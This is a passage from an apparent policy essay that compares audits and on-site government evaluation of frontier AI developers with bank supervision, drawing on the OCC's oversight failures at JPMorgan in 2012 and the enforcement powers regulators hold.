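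How much the audits achieve will depend on the standard the auditors apply. If they check only whether a developer followed its own framework, companies with vague promises will pass more easily than those with strict ones, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. New York's audits of hiring software have a similar weakness because the law doesn't say what result is acceptable. The auditors may also depend on the developer for their fees and next year's contract. If a company releases models every few weeks, a yearly audit will mostly examine decisions that nobody can reverse.

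The EU's code of practice expects developers to have independent evaluators test a model for serious risks before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. The second exception could be important, since few people outside the leading companies can test these systems well.

In the United States, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. The arrangement would resemble supervision of the largest banks, where teams of examiners work on site all year.

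The Senate subcommittee found that the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan in 2012. In 2010 they had asked the investment office to document its decisions about the portfolio, but they didn't pursue the matter when the bank resisted. In January 2012 the bank's routine reports showed the VaR breaches and mentioned a new model that would sharply reduce VaR, but the examiners didn't ask for an explanation. The bank also omitted information about the office from some of its regular reports, and the OCC was slow to notice. Evaluators inside an AI company could make the same mistakes, especially if they relied on summaries from the people they were supposed to check.

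The examiners were more effective afterwards. In January 2013 the OCC and the Federal Reserve ordered JPMorgan Chase to fix its controls, and the bank said that many of the required actions matched its own reviewers' recommendations. In September it agreed to pay about $920 million to American and British regulators. Banks' fear of such penalties gives validators much of their influence at other times.

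AI regulators have only some of the same powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, restrict access to the European market and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has no permanent staff inside the companies. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but it depends on developers' cooperation for access. The United States has no federal regulator for frontier AI.

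A US bank needs a charter and deposit insurance to do business, and the authorities can take both away. They can also remove executives and ban them from the industry. Obstructing an examination is a crime. The law keeps examiners' findings confidential, so banks can hand over embarrassing documents with some confidence. The OCC pays its staff from fees on the banks it supervises, so it doesn't have to ask Congress for a budget each year. Congress could give a new AI agency most of these powers in a single law.

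Experience would take longer to acquire. An examiner who has read validation files from twenty banks can recognise a weak file and ask why one bank's losses on a product are double those of the others. Evaluators at a handful of AI companies would have far fewer files to compare. They would need permission to discuss what they saw with colleagues at rival developers, which the companies would probably resist. They would also need to arrive early enough to read the conditions on an approval before launch.
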